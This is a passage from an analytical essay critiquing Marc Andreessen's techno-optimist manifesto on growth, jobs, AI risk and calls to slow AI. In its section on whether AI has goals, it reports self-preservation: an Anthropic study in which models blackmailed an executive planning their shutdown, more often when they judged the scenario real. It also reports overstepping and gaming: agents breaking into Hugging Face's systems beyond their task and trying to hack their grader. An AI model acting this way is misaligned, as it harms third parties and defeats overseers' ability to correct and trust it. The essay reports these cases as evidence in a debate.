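| 0% | $44 |
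| 50% | $22 |
| 90% | $3.50 |
| 97.8% | $0 |
| 150% | –$24 |

The harm would have to cancel nearly all of the gain before the public lost out. Andreessen is therefore very probably right that the public came out well ahead from American technology as a whole since 1948, though by less than 50 to 1. Individual technologies can still do more harm than good. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run more smoothly but damaged children's brains for decades. An average over all of American business can't show whether AI will be another exception.

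Nordhaus's finding also weakens the claim that markets direct technology best. A company that keeps 2 percent of the benefit has little reason to develop inventions that would help the public enormously but earn the company almost nothing. If it pays for none of the harm, it will sell products that do more damage than good as long as they are profitable. Economists often use such findings to argue for public funding of research. Two of the manifesto's own examples fit that argument. The American military paid for the early internet, and foundations and governments paid for much of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s. Nordhaus, whom Andreessen lists among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, has long argued for a tax on carbon emissions.

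Andreessen replies that technology and the environment are not in conflict, and says that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago. That is about right, but the climate responds to total emissions, and the American total has more than doubled as the population has tripled.

### Comparative advantage and a wage too low to live on

Andreessen's argument about jobs relies on comparative advantage, an idea from the economist David Ricardo. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing the secretary, because typing would take time away from her legal work. By the same reasoning, people should still find work even if machines are better at everything. Andreessen concludes that in a "properly free market" comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

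Ricardo's reasoning is sound, but it implies only that some kind of work will be worth giving people, and that work may still pay too little to live on. Suppose an AI system with a robot body can translate 1,000 pages a day or tend 50 gardens, while Anna can translate 10 pages or tend 2 gardens. The AI system is 100 times as good as Anna at translating but only 25 times as good at gardening, so her comparative advantage is in gardening.

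Now suppose anybody can rent one of these machines for R dollars a day. Tending a garden by machine then costs R/50 dollars, and no customer will pay Anna more than that. She tends two gardens a day, so she can earn at most R/25 dollars a day. Suppose also that she needs $15 a day for food and shelter.

| Daily rent of the machine | Price of tending a garden | Most that Anna can earn in a day |
|---|---|---|
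| $5,000 | $100 | $200 |
| $375 | $7.50 | $15 |
| $20 | $0.40 | $0.80 |

When the machine rents for $20, Anna still has a job, and it is the one in which she has a comparative advantage, as Ricardo's theory predicts, but it pays 80 cents a day. In practice she would probably give up looking for work, and a minimum wage would make it illegal to hire her at that rate. Andreessen could correctly reply that the market was not fully free, but Anna would still be out of work.

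Andreessen's best defence is that AI may stay scarce. If there are only a few machines and each can earn $5,000 a day designing drugs, nobody will waste one on a garden, and Anna does well. But in the same manifesto he wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". The closer he gets to that goal, the closer the rent on a machine falls to the cost of its chips and electricity, and the less Anna can earn. His guarantee of good jobs therefore depends on AI staying scarce, which conflicts with his own goal.

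Andreessen often says that people who worry about jobs are committing what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed. Anna's problem doesn't depend on that belief, because she would still earn 80 cents a day even if there were infinitely many gardens. He also argues that job growth can continue forever because human wants are infinite, but those wants create jobs for people only where hiring a person costs no more than using a machine.

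He also argues that technology must raise wages, because markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity and technology makes them more productive. Marginal productivity is the output an employer would lose if one worker left. Technology reliably raises average productivity, which is output divided by the number of workers, but average productivity can be much higher than marginal productivity. A factory with a thousand robots and one watchman has enormous output per worker, but it would lose very little output if the watchman left.

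Andreessen is right that wages have risen along with productivity over the past 300 years, though they have sometimes lagged for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent.

He also argues that prices would drop even if AI did destroy jobs, a position summed up in a Fortune headline from October 2025. If machines also do the farming and building, Anna's living costs might fall from $15 a day to 50 cents, and then she could live on 80 cents a day. This argument works well for anything machines can make more of, but less well for land and energy, which the owners of AI will also want to buy. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage over tractors at something, but American farmers still got rid of most of them because a horse's feed cost more than its work was worth.

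Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, so they might live on something other than wages. One common proposal is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Andreessen rejects it because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", and that people need to be useful and proud. He accepts a welfare system "that protects the vulnerable", since markets create the wealth to pay for it. But if cheap AI pushed most wages below the cost of living, most people would be vulnerable, and a welfare system that protected them would look a lot like a basic income.

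### The evidence on jobs in 2026

Workers are nowhere near Anna's position yet. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had followed the same path as employment in less exposed ones. The study found no similar gap among experienced workers.

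The 19 percent figure measures the gap between two groups of young people, not the share of young workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The gap is growing: Leng Mou (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that it was about 15 percent on the same measure in July 2025.

The declines in the study are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist workers. The declines contradict Andreessen's claim that technological change increases the need for human work, at least as a claim about every occupation. Employers have also hired fewer young people without changing base pay. If the labour market worked as the comparative-advantage argument requires, pay would have fallen until employers wanted to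 hire them again.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it predates generative AI. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

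A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, mentions other research that similarly found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is more reassuring. It uses a national survey to study American graduates in June, July and August 2026, when any effect of AI should have been easiest to see. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure did not rise significantly either.

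These results can all be true at once. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead widens the gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues measured, but Fairlie and Wu would count her as employed. Andreessen could fairly say that she has moved to other work, as he predicted people would, though she might feel she had lost something.

The evidence so far supports Andreessen against anyone who says that AI has already caused mass unemployment. Even Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact" on the American labour market, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of heavy losses in white-collar work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). But Andreessen claims that employment will stay high at any level of technology,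 and nobody can test that with data from 2026, when AI still can't do most jobs from start to finish.

### Andreessen's latest replies

*Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) describes a March 2026 podcast in which Andreessen called the idea of labour displacement "100% incorrect". He said that every large company is at least 25 percent overstaffed, many of them by 75 percent, and that AI has given them a "silver bullet excuse" for dismissing people they hired too freely during the pandemic.

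This is partly right. Amazon doubled its headcount between 2019 and 2021, and Jack Dorsey, who cut 40 percent of the staff at his payments company Block, admitted that overhiring was part of the reason. But overhiring was worst in the technology industry, and the gap for young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues leave technology firms out.

Andreessen also said that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that companies were cutting. This is reasonable for older layoffs and fits the finding that some of the divergence came before generative AI. But it doesn't rule out AI as a cause of layoffs in 2026, since by his own account AI had improved by then.

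The next month he wrote that "AI job loss" stories "are all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom", according to the progressive outlet Common Dreams, which contrasts this with the 8,000 jobs that Meta cut in May. In the same month his firm published *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026), a longer version of the argument in which one of its partners again accuses worried people of the lump-of-labour fallacy. Fortune reports that Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, has argued that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without destroying jobs on a large scale. But the AI of 2012 could label photographs, so its small effect on jobs is weak evidence about systems that write software.

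By November Andreessen was making a more cautious argument. He now co-leads a task force on jobs and productivity for Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Another member is Chad Jones, one of the economists who found that ideas are getting harder to find. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Andreessen told a conference at the San Francisco Fed that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic impact. He divided the economy into fast-changing industries, such as technology and media, and slow ones, such as health care, education and housing, which he said "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". He expects regulation and other barriers to limit both job losses and productivity gains, and he warned that "we may just continue to stagnate", a concern similar to Thiel's.

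In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen wrote that jobs were safe because markets always find work for people. In November 2026 he gave a different reason, that the law keeps AI out of much of the economy. The two are hard to reconcile, because if regulation is what limits job losses, the deregulation he has campaigned for would increase them. He could reply that he meant the loss of particular jobs, which new ones would replace, but then he would not need to cite regulation to reassure anybody.

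Other speakers at the conference partly supported and partly challenged Andreessen's case. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said that twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year earlier. That might be an early sign of a jobs boom, although startups that use AI heavily may grow with fewer employees. Max Levchin, Thiel's old partner at PayPal, said that AI had made engineers at his lending company, Affirm, five times as productive, so Affirm can keep them all if it wants five times as much software. Erik Wexler, who runs the hospital group Providence, said that AI tools for transcribing appointments save some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day, which suggests that even a heavily regulated industry can change faster than Andreessen expects.

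### Whether more technology can solve any material problem

Andreessen writes that there is no material problem, natural or man-made, "that cannot be solved with more technology". As support, he lists the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, air conditioning for heat, the internet for isolation, and vaccines for pandemics. He ends with poverty, which he admits is still a problem. He considers all the other problems on the list solved, so the list could hardly have supported a different conclusion.

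The physicist David Deutsch, another of Andreessen's patron saints, defends a more careful version. He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, if they have the right knowledge. Even if that is true, the knowledge may come too late, or people may fail to use it. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but people kept dying of smallpox until an international vaccination campaign eradicated it in the 1970s. For most of that time, the world needed organization and money more than a better vaccine.

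Andreessen's own account of housing and health care supports the same conclusion. Builders already know how to put up blocks of flats. If the law stops them, as he says, a better crane won't help much, and he needs a change in the law. That would take a political programme, yet he describes techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, objected to this description the day after the manifesto came out.

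Regulation may not be the whole explanation, either. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay in industries that have become more productive, or they will leave for other work, so concerts get more expensive. Teaching and nursing have the same problem, regardless of regulation. AI might solve it by doing much of the work, but then teachers and nurses would face the same competition as Anna.

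Andreessen's energy target would also run into a physical limit. He wants to raise everyone to "the energy consumption level we have" and then increase that level a thousandfold. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each. If 8 billion people used a thousand times that, the total would be about 72,000 terawatts, and nearly all of it would end up as heat, however clean the source. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so this would add 60 percent to the planet's heating, enough to warm it by some 30°C even without greenhouse gas emissions. With 50 billion people, the extra heat would be almost four times what Earth absorbs from the sun.

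Andreessen could reply that industry can move into space, and he expects people to settle other planets. The limit on energy use on Earth is also far off, since use growing by 3 percent a year would take more than 230 years to rise a thousandfold. The limit is therefore no reason to use less energy now, but growth on Earth cannot be unlimited if it needs ever more energy.

### Fifty billion people

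Andreessen thinks the planet is "dramatically underpopulated" and that its population, now a little over 8 billion, could "quite easily" reach 50 billion. He also writes that the population "may already be shrinking", but the United Nations estimates that it is still growing by roughly 70 million a year and will peak at around 10 billion in the 2080s.

Andreessen says little about why abundance would lead people to have more children. Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere as people became richer, and South Korea, one of the great successes of technology and markets, has fewer than one birth per woman. Andreessen notes that developed societies are losing population. Cheap food and energy might make it possible to feed 50 billion people, but the population would only grow that large if people wanted more children.

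Andreessen's reason for wanting so many people comes from the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource" because they invent ways around shortages. In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over ten years. Simon won, although the world's population grew by more than 800 million in that time. But he didn't believe that natural resources had sharp limits in any sense that mattered to the economy, so he would have rejected one of the premises Andreessen uses to conclude that technology is the only lasting source of growth.

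AI also weakens Simon's argument. If machines do most of the inventing, another billion people will add few ideas that the machines would not have produced. To keep favoring population growth, Andreessen would then need to value those people for their own sake. He may well, since he calls a much larger population the "ultimate payoff" of abundance.

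## Andreessen's argument that slowing AI costs lives

Andreessen also makes a moral case for speed, and more fiercely than his economic one. In the manifesto he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been kept from existing, are "a form of murder". He gives almost no reasons for this in the manifesto. Most are in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 7,000-word essay he published four months earlier, in June 2023.

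### Five fears and his answers

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. Andreessen said he wrote "Why AI will save the world" because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). In the essay, he describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He expects it to give every child a patient tutor and every scientist and doctor a capable assistant. According to NAB Amplify, he calls developing AI a moral obligation. He then responds to five fears about it.

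| Fear | Andreessen's answer |
|---|---|
| AI will kill everyone | A "category error", because AI is not alive and has no goals |
| AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation | Limits on what AI may say will keep growing until a small elite controls it |
| AI will take all the jobs | The amount of work is not fixed, and AI will raise wages |
| AI will cause crippling inequality | Its owners earn most by selling it cheaply to everybody |
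| AI will help bad people do bad things | True, but those things are already crimes, and defenders can use AI too |

Andreessen's last answer concedes the most. Laws against fraud work fairly well because the police can catch a fraudster after the first few victims. Laws work much less well against somebody who releases an engineered virus, since the first offence might kill millions. Andreessen's point about defence is better, and Vitalik Buterin's d/acc proposal to speed up defensive technologies ahead of others is based on a similar idea. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had just blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. But Anthropic could do that because the models run on computers it controls. Andreessen also wants open-source AI to spread freely,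 and once people have downloaded a model, no company can monitor how they use it.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation with an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. When American states banned the sale of alcohol, Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers quietly welcomed them because they profited from selling liquor illegally. For Andreessen, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous. The bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation kept new competitors out, along with anyone paid to warn about AI. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reform after the 2008 crisis, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left them bigger.

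Yandle's theory is good at predicting who will lobby for a rule, but it can't show whether the rule is a good idea. Alcohol ruined lives regardless of how much bootleggers earned from Prohibition. And not everyone who warns about AI profits from doing so. ABC News reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over how his company and its competitors were developing AI, and that Joe Benton, who had worked on safety there, also left and wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". They could be wrong, but they gave up jobs at one of the world's most valuable startups, so they are unlikely to be issuing warnings for profit.

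### China

Andreessen ends the essay with a risk he takes more seriously than the other five, that China rather than the West will dominate AI. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that approach abroad. He answers with Ronald Reagan's line about the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose", and wants American companies to build AI as fast as they can.

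Andreessen compares AI to a toaster to show that it is harmless, but he also says it could decide the fate of the free world. These claims are less contradictory than they may seem, because a tool's owners can use it to do terrible things even if it has no goals of its own. But then misuse must be an enormous danger, and he deals with it rather briefly when the people misusing AI are not the Chinese government. His support for open-source AI also fits awkwardly with his concern about China, because Chinese engineers can download open American models too.

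Andreessen's China argument is stronger against one country slowing down alone than against an agreement between countries to slow down together. It is also precautionary, since he wants America to act before anybody has proved that Chinese dominance would be a disaster, and he rejects this kind of reasoning when other people apply it to AI.

### Whether AI has goals

The rest of the argument depends on the first answer in the table. If AI can't possibly threaten humanity, delaying it saves nobody from it, and nothing offsets the deaths that the delay causes. Andreessen argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival and that nothing similar has shaped AI, which is mathematics and code. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, and he calls the idea that it might develop a mind of its own a "superstitious handwave".

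The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). His central objection is that people can build a machine without being able to control it. Engineers train a language model on huge amounts of text and reward the answers they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they find out afterwards how it behaves. A few months before Andreessen's essay, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened some users, though nobody at Microsoft had programmed it to. Amodei replied more briefly to the claim that AI is just math. According to Fortune (2024), he said that by that reasoning one might as well not fear Hitler, because "the whole universe is math".

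Critics also accuse Andreessen of attacking a straw man, because he refutes the film version of the danger, in which software comes alive and decides to murder people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the best-known people to warn about AI, points out that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee if it's "dead". The robot can do this without being alive or hating anyone, since it only needs to choose actions that lead to a result, as chess programs have done for decades.

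The charge is mostly fair. But Andreessen also asked the doomsayers what hypothesis they were testing and what evidence would prove them wrong. They had little to offer in reply in 2023, though they have more now.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies. In one test, the model handled a firm's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers had deliberately given the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Claude blackmailed him in 55 percent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 7 percent when it concluded that it was a test, so it was not just playing along with an obvious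 fiction.

The clearest case since then happened outside a simulation, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI said its system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and was looking for secret information that would let it cheat. According to ABC News, some researchers think calling this "rogue" makes the AI sound too human, because it was pursuing a goal that people had set.

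Andreessen could use that last point in his defence, since the agents had no ambitions of their own and were trying to pass a test. But he had said that people control AI, and nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on another company. The evidence shows that models will pursue the goals people give them in ways those people would forbid. It doesn't show that any model has, or will have, a lasting goal of its own that would lead it to kill everyone. The danger is therefore uncertain, but fearing it is not a category error.

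### The murder claim

Written out in full, the argument in the manifesto is roughly this:

1. AI will save many lives.
2. Slowing AI postpones this, so people die who would otherwise have lived.
3. Preventing a rescue is morally the same as killing.
4. So anyone who slows AI is guilty of a form of murder.

The first premise is very plausible. Andreessen says AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and "wartime friendly fire". There is already good evidence on car crashes. Waymo researchers found in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, the company's driverless taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on comparable roads. Amodei is, if anything, more hopeful than Andreessen, and believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

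Whether a slowdown postpones AI's benefits depends on what slows down. Waymo's cars don't depend on larger chatbots, so a limit on the most powerful general models would leave them on the road. Drugs are a harder case. Finding a drug a year later could mean curing people a year later, since it must be tested before it can be used. But if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, adding new ones to the queue a year later may cause very few extra deaths. Doctors and companies are also years behind in using the models they already have. So delaying the most powerful models by a year would probably sacrifice less than a year's worth of AI's eventual benefits, though almost certainly some.

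The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a man is drowning. Anna pushed him in, Ben walks past without helping, and Carl holds back a lifeguard who is running to save him until the man is dead. Nearly everybody thinks Anna is a murderer and Ben isn't, though Ben may have behaved very badly. Most people would say that what Carl did is close to what Anna did. Andreessen's argument requires slowing AI to be like what Carl did, and a government that bans a life-saving machine does resemble Carl.

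The resemblance is weaker when the lifeguard might also do harm. If Carl holds her back because he has good reason to worry that her speedboat might hit a crowd of swimmers, he isn't a murderer, even if he turns out to be wrong. Murder also usually requires intent. A drug regulator who asks for one more trial knows that some patients may die waiting, but she is trying to prevent deaths, and nobody charges her with killing them.

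A company that decides to slow its own work is different again. It resembles a lifeguard who runs more slowly than she could, so it is more like Ben than Carl. Andreessen could insist that failing to save people is just as bad as killing them, but he presumably wouldn't accept what that implies about his own firm's investments. Charity evaluators estimate that around $5,000 spent on malaria prevention saves a life, so the $400 million his firm put into Twitter could have saved about 80,000 people.

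### What a year's delay would cost

Calling delay murder doesn't help anyone decide how fast to develop AI, because going too fast may also kill people. Comparing the deaths each could cause is more useful. The following illustration uses round numbers and is not a forecast.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent 10 percent of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would, on average, save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the chance that AI kills everybody by 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points.

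| Share of yearly deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Fall in the risk of everyone's death that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points |

Six million deaths, about the population of Denmark, would be horrifying, and anyone who proposes a delay ought to admit that it might cause that many. But the risk needed to justify a delay is small. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would reduce this to 9 percent, the delay would save 82 million lives on average and cause 6 million deaths. If the whole risk is only one in 10,000, the delay isn't justified, because even eliminating the risk would save just 820,000 lives on average.

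The calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill children too. Counting years of life would therefore usually favour a longer delay, and counting people not yet born would favour it far more. But a delay might not reduce the risk at all, because companies might waste the time or a more careless developer might take the lead. A delay would also postpone any protection AI might provide against other catastrophes, such as pandemics.

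### Jones and Bostrom on the same trade-off

Charles (Chad) Jones, the economist on Andreessen's Federal Reserve task force, worked out a more careful version in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, AI raises people's consumption by a rate g each year, but each year of using it also carries a chance δ of ending humanity. People should go on using it until

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ

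where c is consumption and u(c) is the well-being it brings. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year with a 1 percent yearly risk, the right side is 10, and people should stop when a year of life has become worth ten years of consumption.

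How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal.

| Effect of each further doubling of income on well-being | Years of using AI | Final income, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| Half the last doubling | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| A quarter of the last doubling | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Changing a fairly technical assumption about the value of money raises the acceptable risk from one in fifty to one in three. Economists often find the lower rows more realistic, where growth alone justifies very little risk.

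Longer lives justify much more risk, because a tenth decade of life doesn't lose its value the way a tenth car does. Suppose people die at a rate of 1 percent a year and also care 1 percent less about each later year. The value of their remaining lives is proportional to 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. If AI halves the death rate, that value rises to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. They should accept AI if their chance of surviving its arrival is above 50 ÷ 67, which means a risk of up to 25 percent. Jones gets results of about that size. This supports Andreessen's decision to argue from lives saved rather than from money. But in a 2025 paper, Jones also estimated that it would be worth spending at least 1 percent of national income every year to reduce the risk from AI, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

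The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose four futures Thiel borrowed, has published arguments on both sides. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many people might live across billions of years and many galaxies. He argued that any delay in settling space would prevent an immense number of possible lives, but extinction would prevent all of them, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

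*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people who are alive now. It compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone alive will die of something. If superintelligence could keep people as healthy as young adults, they might live some 1,400 years, compared with the roughly 40 they have left on average. Building it would then give them a longer life on average than never building it, even with a 97 percent chance that it would kill everyone.

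That figure is easy to misuse because it compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and hardly anybody who wants to slow AI proposes never building it. For the choice between this year and next, the relevant figure is in the last row of the table of delays. Waiting a year adds about a 0.7 percent chance that the average person dies too soon to benefit, so waiting is worthwhile if each year of safety work cuts the risk from superintelligence by more than roughly that amount. Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions the best plan is to move quickly until the capability is close and then pause briefly before using it fully, although a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

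This is probably the best argument for speed, and it fully accounts for very large risks. But it leaves out something many people care about: parents may not want to risk their children's lives to extend their own, and most of the people whose lives would be at stake have never agreed to the risk.

### The precautionary principle and nuclear power

Andreessen blames much of the harm done by delay on the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should restrict a technology that may cause serious harm even before anyone has proved that it will. He calls it "deeply immoral" and says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire.

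That depends on which version of the precautionary principle he means. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. That rule would clearly have allowed fire. Stricter versions require inventors to show that a product is safe before they sell it, which would have been difficult for fire. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the most damaging objection to these versions, that they forbid everything, including the bans they call for, because banning a technology can also cause serious harm that nobody has proved in advance.

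Andreessen's main example is nuclear power, which illustrates Sunstein's point because people who opposed reactors out of fear for human life often unknowingly supported a far deadlier source of energy. Coal kills roughly 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. When Germany began closing its reactors after Fukushima, it burned more coal instead, and economists estimated that this caused around 1,100 extra deaths a year.

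Andreessen is wrong, however, that the principle began as a way to block the widespread building of nuclear power plants. Historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, which largely concerned air pollution, including from coal. The American reactor cancellations of that decade had mainly economic causes.

The comparison with AI also has limits. Engineers know what a reactor accident looks like, and even a very bad one kills a limited number of people, so it makes sense to compare nuclear power's average deaths per terawatt-hour with coal's. Nobody can calculate such an average for a disaster that could happen only once. Nuclear power also became this safe partly because regulators insisted on containment buildings and backup cooling. The example is a strong argument for counting the harm caution does, but it doesn't show that the harm is always too great.

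### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei published his proposal on 12 September 2026 for two reasons. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

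Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, which may require antitrust exemptions. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says this does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

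He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models, he says, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". His view fits Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. It also means Andreessen may have been right to oppose a pause when he wrote his essay, even if he is wrong to oppose one now.

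Other insiders had asked for something like this before Amodei did. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It left open when anyone should use them. The signers included the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever.

Elon Musk responded to Amodei by saying "Dario is right". Sam Altman sounded supportive too, but he immediately promised only to let in outside evaluators, which is much easier than building more slowly. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed outright. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can". China was also hostile, calling the plan a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's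 *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

The proposal is also a good test of the bootlegger theory. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that the companies may be sincere but says a slower pace would also help them strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Both observations support Andreessen's suspicion. But Karpf, who grants that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, concludes instead that Amodei should not be in charge of the slowdown, which would still allow someone else to write the rules.

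In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development more generally. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. So on China, he is much closer to Andreessen than the word "deceleration" suggests.

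Andreessen had already objected to laws of this kind in 2023, when, as Fortune reports, he wrote that regulating AI "is the foundation of a new totalitarianism". Thiel shares this fear and has turned it into a theory about the end of the world. The manifesto makes no exception for short or voluntary delays. Read literally, its charge of murder applies to Amodei's proposal and to Altman and Musk, who backed it. Andreessen's firm has invested in both men's AI companies.

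## Technology's supporters who reject the manifesto

In the manifesto, Andreessen divides people into those who want more technology and those who would hold it back. Several of his critics belong to the first group, but they think he treats progress as something people can only speed up or slow down. In their view, people can also choose its direction, which matters as well as its speed.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias writes in his newsletter Slow Boring that technology has almost certainly done more for human life than anything else, but that it doesn't follow that every new technology is good. He kept abandoning drafts of the article, worried that nobody really made such an obvious mistake, until he read the manifesto. He may be slightly unfair to Andreessen, who could admit that some technologies do harm but still say that nobody can tell beforehand which ones will.

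Critics of this kind often agree with most of the manifesto. The statistician Nate Silver, in his book *On the Edge* (2024), counted about 108 statements in it and agreed with 84 percent of them. He thinks the rest are exaggerated, and he objects to accelerationism where AI poses an existential risk. The percentage understates his disagreement with Andreessen because it gives every statement the same weight, so a disagreement about whether to slow AI counts no more than one about markets or growth.

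An admirer of free markets and human ingenuity complains in Mint's *The techno-optimist’s agenda must heed the consequences too* that the manifesto "undermines the very cause it seeks to promote". The economist Noah Smith repeats his endorsement of the manifesto in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, but he wanted to restate the idea in his own words.

### Buterin on profit and direction

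Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* (2023) in reply six weeks after the manifesto came out. He begins by agreeing with Andreessen. He points to a century of rising life expectancy, in which even the world wars caused only dips, and says that delaying technology by a decade would do enormous harm. He also thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious.

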